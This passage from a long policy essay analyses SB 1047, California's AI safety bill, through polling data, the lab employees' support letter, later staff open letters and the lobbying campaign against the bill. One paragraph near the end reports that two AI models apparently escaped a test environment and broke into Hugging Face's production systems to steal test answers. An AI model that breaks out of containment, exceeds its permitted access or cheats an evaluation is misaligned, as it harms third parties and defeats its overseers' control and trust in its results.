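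Proposition 37, a California measure from 2012, is closer to SB 1047. It would have required labels on genetically modified food. Like SB 1047, it sounded sensible, dealt with an unfamiliar technology and faced opposition from large companies. In September a poll by USC and the Los Angeles Times found 61 per cent of registered voters in favour and 25 per cent against, almost exactly the joint poll's figures for SB 1047. Food and agricultural companies then paid for most of the campaign against the measure, which spent about $46 million, roughly five times what supporters spent. By late October support had fallen to 44 per cent, with 42 per cent opposed. The measure lost in November, with 48.6 per cent voting yes.

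Some early majorities last. In September 2016 the Public Policy Institute of California found 60 per cent of likely voters in favour of legalising recreational marijuana, and the measure passed that November with 57 per cent. Californians had argued about marijuana for decades and had voted on legalising it only six years earlier, so they had little to learn from a campaign, whereas very few had ever argued about safety protocols for AI models.

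These are only a few cases, and people remember Proposition 37 partly because the polls changed so much. The gun polls also asked about a principle, while voters had to decide on the details of a particular law. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which leaves things as they are. Still, the comparison is a reason to be more cautious than the joint poll alone would suggest. The supporters' lead in that poll shrank as respondents read more, even though AIPI gave each side about the same space. An industry that could outspend its opponents five to one might have reduced the lead further, and a statewide vote on SB 1047 could well have been close.

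SB 1047 was not on the ballot, so the companies opposing it needed to persuade legislators and the governor. They did not have to change the public's first impression of the bill.

### Whether it would have changed votes

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and so how likely it is to affect their votes. Even an issue that voters agree on almost unanimously may never affect how they vote.

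The AI Policy Institute asked Californians how they would react if their state representative supported SB 1047. Thirty-eight per cent said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, 16 per cent said less likely, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference. Since 59 per cent supported the bill, at least 21 points of that support, more than a third, came from people who did not say they would be more likely to vote for a representative who backed it.

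This kind of question exaggerates how much an issue affects votes, so the 22-point advantage is a weaker reason for a legislator to vote yes than it appears. People are asked about a single bill, just after a dozen other questions about it, and aren't told the candidate's party or record on anything else. "More likely to vote for them" is also an easy way to say "I approve". Taken literally, the figure would mean that support for SB 1047 mattered more than almost anything else in a state election.

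The advantage looks even smaller when the answers are split by party. Democrats were the most favourable, with 47 per cent more likely to support such a representative and 11 per cent less likely, but many of them would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Among independents, whose votes are generally easier to win, 29 per cent were more likely, 15 per cent were less likely, and 56 per cent said it would make no difference. Republicans were nearly balanced, with 30 per cent more likely and 25 per cent less likely.

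AIPI itself acknowledged at the time that AI was less salient than other topics. Voters also had few ways to punish Newsom, because term limits barred him from running for governor again. Any electoral penalty would have had to come later, in a different contest.

V. O. Key described that possibility in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). He used the term latent opinion for views that voters do not actively hold now but that events, or a rival's campaign, might bring out before the next election. On his account, sensible politicians pay close attention to latent opinion and try to guess what voters will think once somebody has told them what the politician did, so a public that has never heard of a bill can still influence its fate.

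A disaster would have been the obvious trigger for voters to care about SB 1047. If an AI model had helped someone attack a power grid in 2025, Newsom's rivals would have told voters that he had vetoed a bill aimed at that danger. AIPI's question about legislators is best understood as a crude measure of this political risk, because AIPI told people about a vote they would otherwise probably never hear of and asked how they would react. The risk was real but remote, while an AI company's threat to leave California or a donor's irritation would have come much sooner.

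### A firm view without knowledge of the bill

A good reply is that voters don't need to know about a bill to have a settled opinion on the question behind it. Someone who has never heard of a particular banking law may be quite sure that banks should not police themselves, and has probably thought so for years. On this view, polls on SB 1047 measured a lasting attitude to powerful companies and dangerous technology rather than an opinion of that particular bill.

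The best test is whether a different pollster finds the same attitude at a different time and without naming the bill. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) did this in *Carnegie California AI Survey*, which polled 1,601 adult Californians in June and July 2025. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and give a detailed plan for preventing harm, including 57 per cent who agreed strongly. That statement is close to a one-sentence summary of SB 1047. The survey also found that 79 per cent wanted the state to protect whistleblowers at technology companies who report illegal uses of AI, while 8 per cent were opposed.

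The same survey found that 53 per cent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, while 3 per cent strongly disagreed. Among Democrats, 60 per cent strongly agreed, compared with 46 per cent of Republicans. The survey also found that 59 per cent did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data, but 72 per cent thought that organisations investing in AI should help write the guidelines for its safe use. Most Californians apparently wanted companies to help make the rules and the government to make them binding.

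So the general attitude was real and outlasted the argument over the bill, but it matched the bill's aims less closely than its supporters might have hoped. Klaus and colleagues asked respondents which AI risks on a list worried them most. Privacy came first at 72 per cent, followed by spam and fraud at 65. Cybersecurity, at 61 per cent, and loss of human control, at 56, were both close to SB 1047's concerns. But only 38 per cent chose the use of AI to build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons, the example that supporters of the bill had used most.

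Many respondents also had no view on more specific questions about AI. When Klaus and colleagues asked whether AI had improved their access to public services, the most common answer, from 37 per cent, was "don't know". When asked whether AI would make California's economy better or worse, 22 per cent didn't know.

Such a general attitude gives a politician a good deal of freedom. Voters who want AI companies under control, and who worry most about privacy and fraud, might be just as content with a law on deepfakes as with one on safety protocols. Newsom would have taken a risk by appearing indifferent to AI, but he didn't have to sign this bill to avoid that.

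### AI opinion in 2025 and 2026

Since the veto, Americans have become more worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys, and each found more people negative than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent felt mainly concern about AI and 9 per cent mainly excitement, so the worried outnumbered the enthusiastic by nearly six to one. Pew's first survey on this, in 2021, worded the question slightly differently and found about two worried people for every enthusiastic one.

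Wording affected the size of these majorities. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected more good. That 34 per cent was nearly four times the share who told Pew they were mainly excited. Opinion leaned the same way in both polls, unlike in the 2024 polls on SB 1047. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

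In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, asked about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 per cent thought it too fast and 8 per cent too slow. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

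These answers look less like non-attitudes than the ones from July 2024. Seven months before the AP-NORC survey, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported answers to a similar question that included a "not sure" option. Only 16 per cent chose it, and 63 per cent said "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC survey. If people had been saying "too fast" only because they lacked another option, offering "not sure" should have lowered that share.

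People don't seem to feel better informed, though. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45 per cent of adults thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in March 2026, compared with 47 per cent a year earlier. People have become more worried, but there is little reason to think that the average voter could explain a frontier AI law any better now than in 2024.

### Concern and priority

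None of these surveys shows that people base their votes on AI. Somebody can be very worried about AI and still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries. To measure priority, a pollster has to ask people to weigh issues against each other.

*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll that asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Respondents answered in their own words rather than choosing from a list. The economy came first with 29 per cent, followed by government ethics and reform with 9 per cent and immigration with 7 per cent. The published results list every answer that at least 4 per cent gave, and AI is not among them.

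Polls closer to the election had similar results. In one, 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Gallup found that the leading issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey that included AI, respondents put the economy and living costs well ahead of it (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

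Polling by David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research found that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. This is compatible with the July survey, in which those three issues also fell below 4 per cent. Nearly a third of voters name the economy and the rest are spread across many issues, so AI can rank above all three and still be a minor issue. Blue Rose also found that people saw AI as a risk to the economy, so some voters who name the economy or jobs may partly have AI in mind.

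Even voters who want stricter rules for AI companies have no obvious way to vote for those rules if they see no difference between the parties. In the July 2026 survey, Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve issues. On AI, 51 per cent agreed with neither, compared with at most 33 per cent on any other issue.

Key's argument depends less on what voters think than on what politicians expect them to think. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, senior congressional staff picked the three issues they believed would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living and 6 per cent chose AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties. They work in Washington, and the survey took place about eighteen months after Newsom's decision, when the public was already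 much more worried about AI. His advisers in September 2024 are unlikely to have thought that more votes depended on AI than these staff did.

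## The lab employees' letter and what a signature shows

Most voters who told pollsters they supported SB 1047 knew very little about it. The people who signed the employee letter knew the technology well, but there were only about 120 of them. Their letter may be good evidence of whether people inside the frontier labs thought the risks were real enough to need a law, but it can't show how many people wanted the bill.

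### What the signatories wrote and who they were

The letter came out on 9 September 2024, three weeks before Newsom's deadline. The signatories wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They described the bill as "a meaningful step forward". Someone could sign the letter without believing that a catastrophe was likely or that the whole bill was well drafted.

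Reports differ on how many people signed the letter. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113 signatories and Axios about 120, while the bill's sponsors claimed more than 120 by the time of the veto. The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, found that 37 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

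The other signatories, at least 76 of them, included current staff of Anthropic and xAI, whose leaders had given the bill some support, and former lab employees. Some signatories were anonymous.

The signatories named in the news came almost entirely from this larger group. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the year before. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had moved to Anthropic, which fellow signatory Chris Olah had co-founded. Rob Keele was xAI's head of legal. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI. None of the six was working for a company that opposed the bill.

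### The argument from cost

Supporters of the bill could argue that the letter should be taken seriously because its signatories understood the technology. Some were also publicly contradicting their employers, which people rarely do for a position they don't hold.

The second half of this argument applies signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An action is evidence of a belief or ability if its drawbacks are worth accepting only for people who have that belief or ability. Suppose that 5 per cent of the employees who believe in a cause would sign a letter for it, but only 0.1 per cent of those who don't. A signature then makes the odds that the signatory believes in the cause 50 times higher. If signing has no drawbacks and pleases one's friends, the figures might be 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent, and a signature would only double the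 odds.

The letter's value depends heavily on what signers risked, which varied a great deal. Anthropic employees who signed were taking roughly the same side as their company, and xAI employees who signed were agreeing with Elon Musk. They may have been entirely sincere, but their signatures don't prove it in the way the argument requires.

The 37 had more to lose. They probably held shares in companies whose managers thought the bill was bad for business, so in their employers' view they were also speaking against their own financial interest. OpenAI had a poor record with critics. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that departing employees had to give up the right ever to criticise the company or risk losing millions of dollars in shares they had already earned. OpenAI retreated from those terms after a public outcry in May 2024.

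In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter calling for better whistleblower protection (The Markup, 2024). The current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Three months later, 15 people at OpenAI backed a bill that their employer was lobbying against, which suggests that staff had become less afraid.

There are also reasons to think signatories took only a modest risk. They disclosed no secrets, and California law already barred employers from punishing workers for their political activity. Experienced AI researchers could easily find other jobs, including at Anthropic. Signing may well have improved a person's reputation among people in the field who worry about catastrophic risk. Anonymous signatories risked even less, although their anonymity prevented the public from judging how much they knew.

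Former employees are usually safer because nobody can fire them. Kokotajlo is a partial exception because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left, at a time when refusing seemed likely to cost him his shares. That refusal was a much stronger signal than anything he signed in September because he risked far more money by it.

The argument that signers had something to lose by signing therefore has some force for the 37 and much less for everyone else. Even for the 37, it shows only that they were sincere, not that they were right.

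### How many of their colleagues agreed

OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in September 2024, so its 15 signatories were a little under 1 per cent of the staff. Google DeepMind probably had between 2,500 and 3,000, which would make its 19 signatories 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. Meta had more than 70,000, but most did not work on frontier models, so a percentage would mean little.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 99 per cent disagreed. To appear on the list, an employee had to agree with the letter, hear about it in time and be willing to sign. The share who signed is the product of three shares:

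signed = agreed × heard in time (of those who agreed) × willing to sign (of those who agreed and heard).

The number of signatures doesn't show whether most people at a lab wanted the bill or only a few did. If 60 per cent of employees agreed with the letter, a tenth of those heard about it and a sixth of those who heard were willing to sign, 1 per cent would have signed. The same share would have signed if 10 per cent agreed, half of those heard about it and a fifth of those who heard were willing.

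For comparison, employees of several labs asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and the company endorsed it, so its staff had little to fear from signing. Yet only 546 of them, or 9.8 per cent, were on the list by the evening of publication. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes this figure from a count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn headcounts. The shares were 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. If only a tenth of employees sign a statement that their own chief executive has signed, it is not surprising that 1 per cent would sign a letter their employer would dislike.

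But OpenAI's staff evidently would sign a letter in large numbers when they cared enough. In November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed one threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. Nearly all of them heard about the letter within hours, and the value of their shares was at stake. SB 1047 prompted nothing similar, so it seems unlikely that most of OpenAI's staff felt strongly about the bill.

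Some lab employees signed an open letter against the bill, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which had 228 entries by mid-September. One signatory listed OpenAI as an employer, one listed Google and three listed Meta. Between the two letters, 37 current employees of the opposing companies signed for the bill and 5 against. This ratio can't be treated as a poll either, because the organisers of each letter looked for people who agreed with them, and an OpenAI employee who disliked the bill had little reason to sign anything while the company was already arguing against it.

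A confidential survey of lab staff would have settled the matter. Nobody seems to have published one, on SB 1047 or on regulation generally.

### The tech workers in the July poll

The nearest substitute is AIPI's July 2024 poll, which supporters sometimes cited as evidence of what people in the industry thought. In the breakdown that the Future of Life Institute published, 64 per cent of respondents who worked in tech supported the bill, 17 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were unsure. Among other respondents, 58 per cent supported it.

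The published tables don't give the number of tech workers, but the percentages imply a range. Each overall result is an average of the figures for tech workers and everyone else, in proportion to their shares of the weighted sample. The bill was "just right" for 60 per cent of all respondents, 49 per cent of tech workers and 62 per cent of the rest. Allowing for rounding, tech workers must therefore have made up at least about 8 per cent of the weighted sample. The shares who were unsure whether Newsom should sign (34, 21 and 35 per cent, in the same order) limit the figure to about 14 per cent. In a sample of 1,000, that is equivalent to 80 to 140 people.

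With so few people and weights as uneven as AIPI's were in July, the margin of error on the 64 per cent is between 13 and 18 points, so the six-point difference from other respondents could easily be chance.

Other answers from the same group are also reasons for caution. Although 64 per cent of tech workers wanted Newsom to sign the bill, only 46 per cent wanted their own legislators to vote for it. The difference is about twenty people, who may have found the question about Newsom easier. Tech workers were also more likely than other respondents to oppose the bill's central idea, mandatory testing of large models for catastrophic capabilities (23 per cent compared with 9 per cent).

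The tech workers in the poll did not represent the frontier labs. "Works in tech" includes chip designers and people who maintain hospital payroll software. California has well over a million tech workers, and the frontier labs employed a few thousand people there, so a random sample of a hundred or so would probably have contained nobody from a lab. The poll does suggest that tech workers as a whole were not hostile to the bill, though opponents often spoke as if the industry were united against it.

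### Knowing the risk and knowing the law

The signatories plausibly understood the technology, but their expertise was more relevant to some parts of the letter than others. Lab researchers were in an excellent position to judge whether companies could test models for dangerous capabilities, because some of them ran such tests. They also knew early how fast models were improving. They needed help from biologists on biological weapons, and most had no special expertise in whether this particular bill would reduce the danger without imposing too great a burden. That depended on how courts would read "reasonable care" and how investors and universities would react. Keele was unusual among the signatories in the news in being a lawyer.

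Saunders and Kokotajlo used their inside knowledge more directly. In their letter of 22 August to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature, they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely. They alleged that the company had released GPT-4 in India too early, in breach of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised most of what the bill required. Specific allegations are more useful than a signature because other people can check them. OpenAI replied that the two had mischaracterised its position. It wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", Digital Trends reported. The pair had argued in their letter that Congress had shown no willingness to act and could override the state's law if it ever did.

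Academics were on both sides. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had written to the same officials on 7 August. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence. They also argued that companies that dismissed the dangers as science fiction should not mind being accountable for them. They wrote before the August amendments, so they were endorsing a stricter bill than the one Newsom received. Hinton signed both this letter and the employees' letter, and Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed twice, so adding up the signatures would count some people more than once.

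Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection ImageNet helped start the AI boom, was probably the bill's best-known academic opponent. In an August article in Fortune, she argued that the bill would make developers liable for what others did with their models and discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would deprive universities and small firms of tools they relied on. She also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. That objection mattered less for the final bill, which exempted downloaded copies, but the fear of liability remained. Li had also recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders opposed the bill, so lab employees were not the only experts with something at stake.

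Company founders and investors made up much of the list of signatories to *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. Anyone could submit a name through a web form, and at least four people appear twice. The signatories also included respected researchers, such as Ion Stoica of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who listed New York University as his affiliation although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Ganguli wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and leave developers free to release open models. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from another group, made much the same point, arguing that the bill's basic fault was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

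Objecting to the open letter, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that companies would have to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. The safest guess would be to copy everyone else, he said, so safety practices would stop improving. The bill's test of reasonable care did compare companies with their rivals, which might have encouraged copying, but it also gave credit for rigour, which might have encouraged companies to do better. Experience working on language models would not help anyone judge which effect would be stronger.

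Events have since supported the signatories on one of their two examples. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and the damage was far below the bill's threshold of $500 million. But in 2024 the lab employees had taken seriously the idea of AI systems carrying out serious cyberattacks, which many opponents had dismissed as fantasy. The incident does not show whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in.

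Newsom could therefore have accepted everything the employees wrote about risk and still had reason to hesitate over the bill. Their letter was good evidence that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the bill was the right response.

### Lab staff letters since the veto

In *Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 letter, former OpenAI employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its nonprofit parent's control over the business. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had talked to both attorneys general. The letter was one of several pressures on OpenAI, and both attorneys general already had legal power over the decision.

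Current staff became much more active in 2026. In February, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI employees published "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter with similar demands to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder. The joint letter eventually had nearly 900 signatories, and staff of rival companies later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left the company over the controversy.

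The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was larger still, with 1,171 signatories soon after publication. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" that process, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

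The number of signatories at OpenAI rose from 15 in 2024 to 394 in 2026, while the workforce grew about sixfold. Staff had probably become more worried, but the two requests were also very different. Employees who signed in 2024 had to endorse a particular bill that the company was fighting, while those who signed in 2026 supported a general request that the company agreed with. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had helped write the joint poll, signed the 2026 statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. People who would disagree about any actual law can sign the same broad request, so a long list of names is not necessarily stronger evidence for a law than a short one.

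The share of signatories who withheld their names gives a rough idea of how risky signing felt. In a copy of the July list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 267 of 1,134 signatories (24 per cent) were anonymous, even though senior executives had signed. The February letter put pressure on the signatories' own employers, and its organisers said that about half of the signatories withheld their names (Diop, *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff*).

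The July statement quickly affected what powerful people were willing to say, though what they said created no binding rules. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman spoke publicly of having discussed the "need" to slow down. In September, Senator Scott Wiener and two legislators from other states called on the companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, according to Wiener's office.

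Early in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three maintained that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they credited Wang with coining the term "pacing" that the July statement made popular, but they did not claim that OpenAI had fired them for supporting it. They wrote that the firings had left their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, fewer OpenAI employees may sign the next letter, even if more of them agree with it.

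## What opponents did and what the governor said

Google, Meta and OpenAI, which employed 37 of the signatories of the letter supporting SB 1047, all worked to stop the bill. They were among more than 150 organisations and individuals that opposed it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. A Senate analysis included a tally in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The tally counted Google and a small startup as one opponent each, so it shows how widespread the opposition was but not how powerful.

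### The frontier labs

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate it. Its first reason was national security. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would compete with them for a small pool of specialists. OpenAI also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill might lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It thought states could usefully address issues such as deepfakes, biased hiring software and data centres.

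Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true. OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the bill, but not to what a safety plan would have to contain. It also named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. By its own description, one backed the new US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one funded AI education. None of them would have required a lab to write or follow a safety plan.

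Meta's main concern was open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, said Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but feared for open-source innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta had released its Llama 3 models that April and counted 20 million downloads by August. A company that releases its weights can't watch what people do with its models, so it worries more about a duty to take care against misuse than a company that keeps its weights private does. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also opposed the bill, as Roll Call noted, so the concern extended beyond companies with frontier models to sell.

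Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns about the bill. Meta told him that it threatened to make California a bad place to develop and release AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

### Investors and startups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, ran the most visible campaign against the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 would affect startups despite the $100 million threshold, because several startups it had funded had raised more than that to pay for training. It said company officers would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, to risk estimates that nobody could make precisely. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the lists useless. The firm also argued that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism,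 that "reasonable assurance" was too vague a standard, and that building biological weapons and attacking computer networks were already crimes.

The August amendments dealt with some of this by removing the perjury clause and the words "reasonable assurance". The point about startups was weak from the beginning, because a company that raises $100 million need not spend it all on training one model. The firm also counted three existing models that developers had trained from scratch with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. But the bill applied that lower threshold only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

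Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument still applied after the amendments. The Supreme Court does not allow a state to burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify, and the firm argued that SB 1047 would do so. Wiener had told the firm that the bill would apply to developers outside California. The firm replied that nothing in the text required a developer to have any connection with the state, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could avoid the law by moving out of California. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on the argument.

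Y Combinator, which invests in young companies and trains their founders, brought startups into the fight over the bill. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) describes how Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, asked companies to write to an Assembly committee and invited every AI founder in Wiener's district to an event in late July. More than 100 founders came. Wiener took their questions in person, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, came unannounced to attack the bill. Lowe wrote up the discussion and circulated his account in Sacramento. At Lowe's urging, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, asked Newsom on 26 September to veto the bill.

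Tan and other investors said they were defending "little tech" against the giants. That was true of many founders at the event, but less true of the investors. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both invested in OpenAI, as The American Prospect pointed out, and Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in Facebook.

Some of what the investors told the public about the bill was wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed how certain developers had to be that a model was safe, what perjury meant, how far the shutdown duty went and which developers the bill covered. Lovely's *Lies and deception* cited Andreessen Horowitz's claim that developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for certain dangerous purposes, although the bill expressly said that it did not demand certainty. It also cited a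 letter, organised by Y Combinator and signed by dozens of founders, which warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, although the perjury clause applied only to people who deliberately lied to the state. Lovely was writing as a critic of the campaign, but both claims are easy to check against the bill. He accepted that other opponents, including Dean Ball, had argued in good faith.

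### Trade groups

On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on behalf of itself and 13 other groups, asking him to veto the bill. The others included the National Venture Capital Association, the tech lobby group TechNet and the Insights Association, the trade body whose guidance on push polls is relevant to the Chamber's own survey.

The Chamber compared AI developers to engine makers, arguing that it would be absurd to make the designer of a powerful engine guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. This overstated the duty in the final bill, which was to take reasonable care. But the underlying worry was real, because a court would have had to decide how much care a developer owed against misuse by strangers, perhaps years later. The Chamber also warned that the state could lose tens of millions of dollars in future tax revenue, and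 offered to support an executive order or a different bill the next year.

The Chamber also objected that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, which made it too broad and also too narrow, since developers could still build cheaper models that were just as dangerous. Newsom made much the same point in his veto message 23 days later.

National groups also opposed the bill. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and argued that it would deter small businesses from using open models to compete with larger rivals. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon, said the bill was "based on science fiction fantasies". It also released an AI-generated song to ask Newsom for a veto.

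### Members of Congress

Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it reached him. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised their letter. They wrote that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring present harms such as disinformation and deepfakes.

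Four days after the committee amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that the changes were an improvement but that they still objected to the bill. They would support the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, but they thought the bill relied on tests and standards that scientists had not yet developed. To prevent biological and chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons, because Californians could download a dangerous open model released in another state. They also feared that a law covering only a few large firms would give those firms influence over the regulator. Supporters doubted this because three of the largest firms were fighting the bill, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

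Nancy Pelosi issued a statement on 16 August calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Garrison Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. Pelosi represented San Francisco, where many AI companies are based. In their Politico report, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, White and Korte (2024) wrote that Wiener hoped to win Pelosi's seat when she retired, and that many people saw her statement as a way to weaken a likely rival to her daughter.

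Lovely also looked for financial ties. Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leading AI companies and investors, and their employees, had given more than $2.7 million to Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who all represented parts of Silicon Valley. But that sum is weak evidence about why the three opposed this bill, because it covers their whole careers and includes gifts from employees who may have been their constituents.

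### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic (2024) was critical at first, telling the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood. It wanted the state to make labs write and publish safety plans, as Anthropic already did, but not to dictate their contents. The company had spent months drafting its own plan and had still found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. It thought a new state agency might be wrong about which measures worked. It proposed relying on deterrence instead. Labs could design their own plans, but a lab whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

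Wiener accepted some of its requests and refused others.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| End most enforcement before any harm | Fines limited to actual harm or an imminent threat, but court orders still possible earlier |
| Remove the perjury clause | Removed |
| Consider the quality of a lab's plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Included |
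| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower clauses | Contractors still covered |

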